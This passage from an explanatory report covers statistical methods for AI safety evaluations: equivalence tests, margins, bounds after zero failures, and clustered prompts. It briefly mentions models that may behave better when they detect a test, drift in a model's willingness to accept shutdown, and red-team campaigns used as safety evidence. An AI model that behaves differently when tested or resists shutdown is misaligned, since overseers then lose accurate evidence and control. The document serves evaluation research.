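The number of items therefore depends on disagreement, not on how hard the test is. With a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, needs 2,164 items and GPQA, a harder science test, needs only 749. But his formula uses 0.84 where an equivalence test needs 1.28, so his "80% power" is about 60%. The correct numbers of items are about 39% higher, roughly 3,000 and 1,040. His original figures are correct for a non-inferiority test, which is probably what most users of compressed models want.

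Singh also applied TOST to the comparisons, again with a margin of 2 points. Among 1,398 comparisons that involved models from 2023, each on a single task, 4.9% showed equivalence and 26.5% showed a significant difference. Among 309 comparisons that involved newer models, 17.2% showed equivalence and 6.1% showed a significant difference. The rest showed neither, so the evaluations were too small to establish either. The counts imply that 11 comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different, like the two-model example with a margin of 0.5 points.

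Equal averages can hide changes that matter for safety. Two models can have the same violation rate but fail on different prompts. A new model that stops giving mildly rude answers but starts giving weapons advice could pass any of these tests.

### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian analyst can declare the same range, −m to m, called a region of practical equivalence, and calculate the posterior probability that the difference lies inside it. In the two-model example, with a very wide continuous prior, that probability is about 78% for a margin of 0.2 points and almost 100% for 0.5 points. At the 0.2-point margin, the remaining 22% equals the p-value of the upper test, so the two methods give nearly the same result. Under a common rule, the analyst claims equivalence only if the central 95% of the posterior lies inside the region, which is slightly stricter than TOST at the 0.05 level.

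The other Bayesian version is a Bayes factor for an interval null. Lovric writes it as

$$BF_{01} = \frac{\int_{|\theta| \le m} L(\theta)\,\pi_0(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_{|\theta| > m} L(\theta)\,\pi_1(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

Here L is the likelihood of the data, π₀ is the prior for differences inside the margin, and π₁ is the prior for differences outside it.

Lovric claims that interval nulls remove the Jeffreys-Lindley conflict, in which a barely significant result from a huge sample favours the point null. The claim is correct when the p-value stays at 0.05 as the sample grows, because the observed difference then shrinks until it is well inside the margin, and both the Bayes factor and the equivalence test support the interval null. In the two-model setting with a margin of 0.2 points, a result with p = 0.05 starts to pass TOST at about 130,000 prompts per model.

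However, his argument covers only estimates that fall well inside the margin. The next table uses the same data as the two-model example but varies the margin. The priors are the earlier half-point prior and the default prior with a scale of 20 points, each split at the margin into an inner and an outer part.

| Margin (points) | TOST p | Bayes factor, half-point prior | Bayes factor, default prior |
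|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.9 to 1 against the interval null | 20 to 1 for |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.5 to 1 for | 70 to 1 for |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 8.7 to 1 for | 450 to 1 for |
| 0.5 | 0.00000002 | 37 million to 1 for | 2.5 billion to 1 for |

With a margin of 0.01 points, the null interval is so narrow compared with the standard error that it behaves like a point null. The Bayes factors are the same as before and still conflict with the ordinary p-value of 0.019. TOST could not pass here whatever the results, because the developer would need more than 10 million prompts per model for the 90% confidence interval to fit within the margin.

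The row for 0.1 points is more troubling, because the default prior yields 70 to 1 in favour of a difference inside the margin even though the observed rise of 0.15 points lies outside it. That prior places most of the probability outside the margin on differences of many points, which the data rule out far more firmly than they rule out a difference below 0.1. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of the interval null would be almost 99%, compared with 22% under a single wide continuous prior.

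A larger suite doesn't fully resolve this conflict. Suppose the observed rise stays 1.96 standard errors above a margin of 0.2 points as the suite grows, so that a one-sided test always rejects "the rise is at most 0.2" with p = 0.025. The default Bayes factor still favours a difference inside the margin by about 3 to 1, and it stays near that figure as the developer adds prompts. With a point null it would grow without limit, so interval nulls remove the most extreme part of the conflict. They remove the rest only if the two priors have similar densities at the margin. For a safety report, the posterior probability from one continuous prior is easier to defend, because it barely depends on the prior scale in a suite this large.

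### Equivalence results for language models

Large sample counts can overstate how much evidence such a test rests on. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes text and a large language model checks it, which speeds up the large model. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether an unsafe draft model could make the large model's answers less safe. The study had a core of 16,783 samples and an expansion of 48,072, of which 44,066 had a matching run to compare with. Using TOST with a margin of 3 points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed, and in the other two the observed difference was exactly zero.

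All these samples come from a battery of only 953 prompts, which Kadadekar ran with different draft models, settings and random seeds. The large model always chose its most probable next word, so repeated runs add little new information. He puts the smallest difference the core could reliably detect at 7.4 to 8.3 points, more than twice the margin. The comparisons could still pass because the paired responses were nearly identical. In one part of the core, only 2 to 4 of the 953 verdicts changed for each pair of models.

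The evidence is weaker for single tasks. One task has only 50 prompts, so a single changed verdict can move its score by 2 points, and even if no verdicts change, the true change rate could still be nearly 6%. The strongest support for Kadadekar's conclusion is probably the algorithm itself, since the large model checks every word. A draft model trained to prefer harmful answers produced exactly the same output as the normal one in all 4,006 comparisons, as expected from the algorithm.

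A result can also look very precise because the responses never vary. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight models could report that someone had altered their internal computation. Each of the 11,216 trials paired an altered run with an unaltered sham run. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model's report ranks the altered run above the sham, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007. An equivalence test put their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

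If the models had answered yes or no at random, the standard error alone would have been about 0.33 points. A limit this tight suggests that nearly all pairs received the same answer twice. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, although its stated confidence separated altered runs from shams (AUROC 0.647). The finding about yes-or-no reports is convincing, but it doesn't rule out other signs of the change in the models' output.

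Two models can pass an equivalence test simply because the measurement can't detect a difference between them. For example, a judge that labels every response harmless would give both models identical violation rates, and they would pass at any margin. Ferrara therefore fine-tuned a model to report the alterations and ran it through the same procedure, and it scored close to 1.

Kaplan built this kind of check into a method for detecting drift in a model's dispositions, such as its willingness to accept being shut down. The method should find no difference between two samples from the same model, and a growing difference as models are fine-tuned on larger shares of harmful medical advice. A null result comes with an estimate of how large a change the method could have missed. Kaplan also adopts equivalence bounds, fixed in advance, from earlier work on the quality of model outputs. Two of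 the three test batteries each contain 30 questions in six wordings, and the statistics treat the 30 questions as independent rather than the 180 wordings.

His results also show that a finding of "no change" in one setting may not hold in another. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, a version trained on 75% harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share increased. A developer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, could have wrongly reported equivalence for customers who turn reasoning off.

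### Who sets the margin

The margin is the number most open to dispute in an equivalence test, and in AI evaluations the people making the claim usually choose it themselves or leave it out. Singh audited 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents that a compressed model matched its original, and found that none stated a margin in advance.

Drug regulators have worked on this problem for much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require equivalence trials to show that a generic drug performs like the brand-name one (Trebach, Graebner and Su, 2026, in *Evidence-Based Toxicology*). In non-inferiority trials, the margin is how much worse than the established drug a new drug may be. Under FDA guidance, the margin may not exceed the established drug's benefit over a placebo, and it should normally be smaller, depending on how much of that benefit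 doctors would be willing to lose.

The second step matters more for language models. Suppose safety training lowered a model's violation rate from 12% to 2%. A margin that preserved half the benefit would be 5 points, so a new model could more than triple the old violation rate and still be "not inferior". Margins borrowed from medicine have the same weakness. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its choices with those in clinical trials, including trials of antibiotics for children with pneumonia (a margin of 8 points) and HIV drugs (12 points). Those margins were set for treatment outcomes in specific diseases and don't establish how many extra violations are acceptable.

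*Confidence Is Not a Promise* offers a better principle, which is to use a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a human review. Its own margin of 2 points is also about the smallest that its paired comparisons could show. Many teams are tempted to choose a margin to suit their data, because one that the data can't meet is of little use to them. But if the data can support only a large margin, the suite may be too small.

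The bee guidance led to a dispute of this kind. Risk assessors from industry and the public sector simulated field studies of a harmless pesticide and found that most failed EFSA's test. They proposed measuring the fall in colony size from the lower end of the control group's 90% confidence interval instead of from its average. This makes the test more lenient, especially for the smallest and noisiest studies, where the interval is widest. Wintermantel and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each effect size and found that the proposal didn't improve the trade-off between wrongly passing and wrongly failing a pesticide. Only EFSA's version reliably caught pesticides whose effects exceeded the limit. The harmless pesticide had failed because the simulated studies had too few sites, so the remedy is to use more of them.

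### Margins chosen after the data

A developer who has already seen the interval of 0.045 to 0.255 points can pick a margin of 0.3 and pass. Small changes in the margin often change the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) compared eight similarly rated models in pairs. All 28 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but only 24 were with a margin of 3.

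*PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, used a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed. The paper labels the analysis exploratory and states that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible. It used stricter 98% intervals to account for the five claims, but that doesn't correct for choosing the margin late.

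Testing a range of margins helps if the range is wide. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points and reports that its verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1. The 3-point margin has a practical meaning because it is below the smallest gain from moving up to a larger model (5.2 points). But the range is narrow, which suggests that a margin slightly above 3.1 would change at least one verdict.

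Researchers who haven't set a margin in advance can also report the smallest one at which their data would have passed the equivalence test. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether giving two versions of a judge the same facts would bring their scores closer together. They found no clear effect and reported that TOST excludes effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more. Reporting a null result this way is useful because readers can compare the figure with their own margins. It becomes misleading only if someone later presents the figure as a margin set in advance.

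### Rare harms

A margin in percentage points can be far too wide for a rare harm. A rise of 0.5 points is a 25% increase if the old model's violation rate is 2%, but it multiplies the rate by six if the old rate is 0.1%. At the lower rate, the formula would also give a sample size of only about 500 prompts per model. Each model would then produce half a violation on average, which is too few for the normal approximation to hold.

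The alternative is a relative margin, such as a ratio of 1.25 between the two violation rates. Regulators use this kind of margin for generic drugs, requiring the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of drug exposure to lie between 80% and 125%. Ecologists sometimes use much wider margins. *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms* uses hypothetical limits of one half and 2 for counts of insects and other organisms, and even with these limits, small simulated studies often failed to show equivalence when the true counts were equal.

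With a relative margin, power depends more on the number of violations than on the number of prompts. Showing non-inferiority with a margin ratio of 1.25 and 80% power takes about 250 violations from each model if their true rates are equal. That means about 12,500 prompts per model at a violation rate of 2%, 250,000 at 0.1% and 2.5 million at 0.01%. The two-model example passes because the 90% interval for its ratio, 1.02 to 1.13, is well below 1.25.

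For the rarest harms, a relative margin therefore usually requires too many test requests to be practical. A developer could combine the two kinds of margin by allowing a 25% rise or a small fixed number of extra violations per million requests, whichever is larger. The fixed number should depend on the severity of the harm, with fewer extra violations allowed for weapons advice than for rude answers.

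### Small losses over successive releases

A model can pass every non-inferiority test and still become much worse over time. Suppose each release raises the violation rate by 0.15 points, and the developer compares each new model with the previous one, using a margin of 0.5 points and 100,000 prompts per model. Almost every release will pass, but after ten releases the rate will have risen from 2% to 3.5%. Drug researchers call this biocreep, and it can happen when they test each new drug against the last one approved.

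Comparing every release with the original model prevents a series of small rises from adding up to a large one. In the same example, the second release would pass about 92% of the time, the third about 19% and the fourth almost never. The developer would have to keep the original model available for new prompts, and rescore its stored responses whenever the judge changes. The developer would also have to treat the half point as the total allowed across all releases, so after a rise of 0.3 points in the first release, the second could add only 0.2.

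## What zero or few failures show about rare harms

When a harm is too rare for a comparison between two models to be practical, a developer can still put an upper bound on a single model's violation rate. The evidence is often a run with no violations, which can rule out high violation rates but is weak evidence about low ones.

### The upper bound after a clean result

If a model's true violation rate is p and the items are independent, the model gets through n items without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

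$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no violations in 520 items, the size of AdvBench, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. With none in 2,100 items, the upper bound is 0.14%, or about 1 in 701.

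This bound is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also covers runs with a few violations. For k violations in n items, the upper bound is the rate p that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

At that rate, a run would have k violations or fewer only 5% of the time.

| Violations | 520 items | 2,100 items | 12,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.14% | 0.025% |
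| 1 | 0.91% | 0.23% | 0.040% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 0.30% | 0.052% |
| 3 | 1.48% | 0.37% | 0.065% |
| 5 | 2.01% | 0.50% | 0.088% |

Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. The true rate lies above the bound in at most 5% of repeated runs, and usually in somewhat fewer, so the bound is conservative.

AILuminate's top grade allows 12 violations in 12,000 responses, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate for that result is 0.16%, above the grade's limit of 0.1%. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, a developer could have no more than 6 violations.

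Reports should also state whether the bound is one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. This replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 3.7, so the upper bound for 520 items with no failures is 0.71% instead of 0.57%.

Kaur also turns the question around and calculates how often a model with a given true rate would produce a clean result.

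| True violation rate | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that violates policy once in 1,000 responses would, more often than not, show no violations on 520 items. It takes 2,995 items to bring the chance of such a clean result below 5%. Like a p-value, this chance is not the probability that a model with a clean result has that violation rate.

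### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Suppose the developer has two rates in mind, an elevated rate p₁ that would be unacceptable and a lower rate p₀ that would be fine. Each item comes back clean with probability 1 − p₁ under the elevated rate and 1 − p₀ under the acceptable one. Multiplying over n independent items and dividing gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{clean} \mid p_0)} = \left[\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right]^n$$

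This is a Bayes factor in which each hypothesis allows only one rate. With 520 items and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it equals 0.77. A developer who started at even odds would still give the elevated rate a probability of 44%.

For small rates, the logarithm of the ratio is approximately −n(p₁ − p₀). The strength of the evidence from a clean result therefore depends on how many more violations are expected at the elevated rate than at the acceptable one. In the last example, the expected numbers are 0.52 and 0.26, so seeing no violations barely helps distinguish the two rates. A clean result shifts the odds tenfold when the expected numbers differ by about 2.3. Kaur gives the number of items needed when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

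| Elevated rate | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 items are enough for a tenfold shift if the elevated rate is 1%, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. None of the eight suites in the paper is large enough for a tenfold shift at 0.1%. If 100,000 items is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot achieve even a twofold shift once the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. (How large a shift to demand depends on the costs of being wrong.)

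Kaur's paper is an unreviewed preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. The formulas are simple enough to check by hand, and the figures above are correct. But the harm rates are assumptions, which Kaur describes as "defensible rather than authoritative". The paper doesn't establish which row of the table applies to a particular model and harm.

The factor of one half is also a choice. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, a tenfold shift takes about 2,300 items if the acceptable rate is practically zero, but about 23,000 if it is 0.09%.

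### One violation compared with none

If exactly one of the n items produces a violation, the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_1}{p_0}\left[\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right]^{n-1}$$

The violation favours the elevated rate by a factor of p₁/p₀, while the clean items favour the acceptable rate. The next table compares the two results for 520 items, again with the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate.

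| Elevated rate | No violations | One violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 6.8 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.8 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.2 to 1 for the elevated rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.5 to 1 for the elevated rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.9 to 1 for the elevated rate |

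Kaur concludes that, with 520 items, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure when the elevated rate is above 0.133%, and weaker evidence below that. This is correct, but above about 0.267%, a single violation is also evidence for the acceptable rate. At 1%, for example, the elevated rate would produce 5.2 violations on average and the acceptable rate 2.6, so a single violation is more likely under the acceptable rate. A single violation is evidence for the elevated rate, but weaker evidence than a clean result, only when the elevated rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%. With 100,000 items, that range is about 0.0007% to 0.0014%.

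A single violation also looks weak in the table because the two rates are close. One violation can favour the elevated rate by at most p₁/p₀, which is 2 here. For a catastrophic harm, the acceptable rate might be 1 in 100,000 and the elevated rate 1 in 1,000. One violation in 520 items would then favour the elevated rate by about 60 to 1, while zero violations would favour the acceptable rate by only 1.7 to 1.

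Sometimes the question is whether a model can ever produce a dangerous output. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that it can. If the test wrongly reports such a failure 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1. A clean result is almost no evidence that the model can't produce a dangerous output, because a model that rarely produces one would usually pass too. Kaur warns against comparing the 20 with the ratios in the table, since they apply to different questions.

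### The trap of a rate of exactly zero

A developer with a clean result may want to claim that the model never produces the harm. The Bayes factor for a point null seems to support this claim strongly. If the rate is exactly zero, a clean result is certain. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable beforehand, the average probability of 520 clean items is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^{520}\,dp = \frac{1}{521}$$

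Passing all 520 items gives a Bayes factor of 521 to 1 in favour of a failure rate of exactly zero, and with even prior odds the posterior probability of a zero rate is 99.8%. But a model that fails once in 10,000 responses would also pass all 520 items 95% of the time, and it would produce about 1,000 violations over ten million similar requests.

The uniform prior produces this misleading result because it places 99% of its probability on violation rates above 1%, and the 520 clean items easily rule out most of those rates. A prior spread evenly between 0 and 1% reduces the Bayes factor to 5.2 to 1, and one spread evenly between 0 and 0.1% reduces it to 1.3 to 1. The clean items are therefore strong evidence against high violation rates, but almost no evidence that the rate is zero rather than low.

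The result also depends on assigning half the prior probability to a rate of exactly zero. With the uniform prior alone, there is only a 5% probability after the 520 clean items that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The extra weight on zero is hard to defend for a language model, which usually chooses each word at random from a probability distribution. Nazeri and colleagues point out that alignment training can make a harmful response extremely improbable, but rarely impossible. An upper bound on the failure rate avoids this problem because it leaves open whether the rate is zero.

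### Bounds from other certification methods

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a regulator first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer then tests the system with RoMA and gRoMA, two existing statistical tools. RoMA makes many slightly altered versions of one input and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability of an error. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For an observed average p̂ over n inputs, the 95% upper bound is

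$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the scores be independent and lie within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so it works for graded scores like StrongREJECT's, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval does not work. But it does not use the variance of the scores, which is small when failures are rare, so its bound is very loose for yes-or-no results with few failures.

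| Upper bound after no violations | 520 items | 2,100 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 0.57% | 0.14% | 0.003% |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.39% |

Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. The bounds are too loose to use at their suggested target, a failure probability of one in a billion. At 99% confidence, the Hoeffding margin alone requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, whereas the exact bound requires about 4.6 billion inputs with no failures. They use an automatic braking system as an illustration but did not certify a real one.

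The normality assumption is another weakness for language models. When researchers tested such models on text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check even after transformation. Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exhaustive calculation in which RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values (for example, 94.44% against 94.61%). That error is small for a failure rate of about 5%, but larger than many of the harm rates in this section. RoMA also covers only random variation in the inputs, not deliberate attacks.

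Nazeri and colleagues use a different method, which gives a lower bound on the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a particular prompt. Their algorithm explores the tree of possible responses word by word, looking first at branches where the model's internal activity resembles that of known harmful responses. It adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The true probability is at least this total, even if the search misses most of the harmful responses.

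In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, and the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2% at the highest randomness setting. The search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million, so the upper and lower bounds on the true probability differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The upper bound is high partly because the researchers limited each method to 1,000 generated tokens (words or pieces of words), which yielded only about 70 sampled responses.

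The lower bound holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence. It can show that a model is unsafe by refuting a claim that the failure rate is zero or below a very small limit, but it can't show that the rate is low enough. Computing it requires access to the model's internal activity, and the result depends on the judge. In the experiment above, the judge flagged any response containing one of three chemical names, so the bound is certain only for the rate of responses containing those names, which may not include useful instructions for an attacker.

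### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers were already having this argument about aircraft software in 1993, when Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one.

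Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and each later fix improves reliability less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time without failure. The same applies when a developer retrains a model after finding a violation, since the earlier clean responses came from a different model.

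Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what failure-free operation implies about the future. If an observer starts with no useful prior knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The system thus has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. Similarly, with a uniform prior, 520 clean test items imply an even chance that the next 521 will all be clean, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the next million will be.

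Test hours matter less for a language model, because a developer can run many copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli recognised a similar exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. With one real input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing would take 16 days. For a chatbot, the work of testing depends on the number of responses. Showing with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion responses with no violations, and a judge would have to score every one.

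In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made far more extensive testing possible, but add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method for recognising failures are completely trustworthy. They also correct people who cite their earlier paper for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

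### Prior evidence and more discriminating tests

Prior evidence can replace some of the test items. For example, a developer whose prior evidence is worth 2,000 clean items would need only about 1,000 more, instead of 2,995, to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.1%.

The 2,000 is hard to justify. A developer could cite an earlier model's record, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also calculate that if each project has the same unknown chance of success, then after n successes in n attempts, the next will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five acceptable models in a row would therefore give the sixth only a 6 in 7 chance of being acceptable. Combining such a record with clean test results helps, but in their view not dramatically.

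*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to use prior knowledge without treating it as precise. The method starts from a set of plausible priors and reports the range of posteriors that results, so readers can see how much a claim depends on the prior. For example, if people disagreed about whether the prior evidence was worth nothing or 2,000 clean items, 1,000 new clean items would give upper bounds from 0.30% down to 0.10%. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents that carry information from one task to the next.

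Prior evidence can sometimes justify giving special weight to the possibility that a system's failure rate is exactly zero. Littlewood and Strigini describe good development practice and proofs about software as evidence for a "probability of perfection". This makes sense for a short program that engineers can analyse completely, but there is no comparable reason to expect perfection from a language model.

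A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can also reduce the number of items needed. Kaur replaces the two violation rates with q₁, the probability that a testing procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀, the same probability for an acceptable model. If n independent tests find no harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose a skilled team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If a fixed set of prompts had violation rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a violation to provide equally strong evidence. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model. A high success rate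 against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed attack good evidence of safety.

These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. To estimate q₁, the developer has to run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the reference model may make the procedure look more effective than it is.

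A tester who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one campaign rather than a hundred independent tests. Counting each prompt as a separate test would wrongly turn a ratio of 9 to 1 into 9¹⁰⁰ to 1.

Where neither approach provides enough evidence, engineers can avoid relying on a single component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that didn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with stricter requirements needed separate safeguards. An AI developer could add a filter that checks a model's responses, but couldn't simply multiply the two failure rates. Experiments found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a prompt that fools the model may also produce a response that fools the filter. If each fails once in 1,000 times, the combined rate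 could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000, and showing that it is at most one in a million would again take about three million clean responses.

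## Errors that more items do not remove

Three million clean responses support an upper limit of one failure in a million only if the prompts are independent, the judge makes no mistakes and real requests resemble the prompts. Adding prompts does not correct for failures of these assumptions. The standard error still shrinks, so the developer can end up with a precise but wrong estimate of the failure rate in real use.

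### Families of similar prompts

Writers of safety suites often start from a template and reword it many times. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next version too, so the second response adds less information than a response to an unrelated prompt would. For families of m prompts whose scores have a correlation of r within each family, the variance of the average exceeds the usual formula by a factor called the design effect:

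$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of n.

Suppose the prompts in the two-model example came in families of 31 rewordings, again with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect would be 4, which doubles the standard error.

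| | Independent prompts | Design effect of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective prompts per model | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| z | 2.35 | 1.18 |
| p | 0.019 | 0.24 |
| 90% interval (points) | 0.045 to 0.255 | −0.06 to 0.36 |

The observed rise is still 0.15 points, but it is no longer significant. The new model also now fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.3 points, so the clustering weakens the evidence against meaningful harm as well as the evidence for harm.

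The staff need new templates, because more rewordings of the existing ones would barely help. With k families, the effective sample size can never exceed k/r. Each model in the example has about 3,200 families, so its limit is about 32,000, however many versions of each template the staff write.

Miller drew attention to this problem in 2024. His clustered standard error doesn't require an estimate of r, because it adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. Scores that err in the same direction then reinforce each other. For a large test it is approximately

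$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_k^2}$$

Here k is the number of clusters, and each D is the sum of the differences between one cluster's scores and the overall average. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three capability tests. Squaring his ratios of clustered to ordinary standard errors gives the design effects below.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Effective sample size |
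|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP, but its effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is nearly three times as large. DROP's figures imply a correlation of about 0.54 between questions on the same passage. At that correlation, adding unlimited new questions on DROP's 588 passages would raise its effective sample size only to about 1,090.

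Comparable figures for safety suites are scarce. None of the nine public safety disclosures Kaur reviewed gave enough information to work out the dependence between responses. Kaur also warns against using an effective sample size to calculate the exact upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If AdvBench's 520 prompts formed 52 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, modeling the clustering would raise the bound from 0.57% to about 0.8%, whereas using the effective sample size would raise it to 1.1%.

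### Counting prompts or counting responses

Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Kaur describes a case from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts, and in four cases the model gave a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal.

Counted by prompt, the rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing the 4 flagged prompts by the 1,640 responses mixes two units, so the result of 0.24%, with an interval from 0.07% to 0.62%, is not a valid rate per response. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the model gave between 4 and 20 harmful responses, and the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The responses also weren't independent, since one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples.

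Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses. This is true for ordinary users, but the rate per prompt is more relevant for attackers, who can send the same prompt five times and need only one harmful answer. Anthropic could have covered both cases by publishing the number of harmful responses to each flagged prompt.

Software can handle the clustering once the developer has chosen the unit. For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes a function that resamples whole clusters instead of single responses.

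### Items that tell models apart

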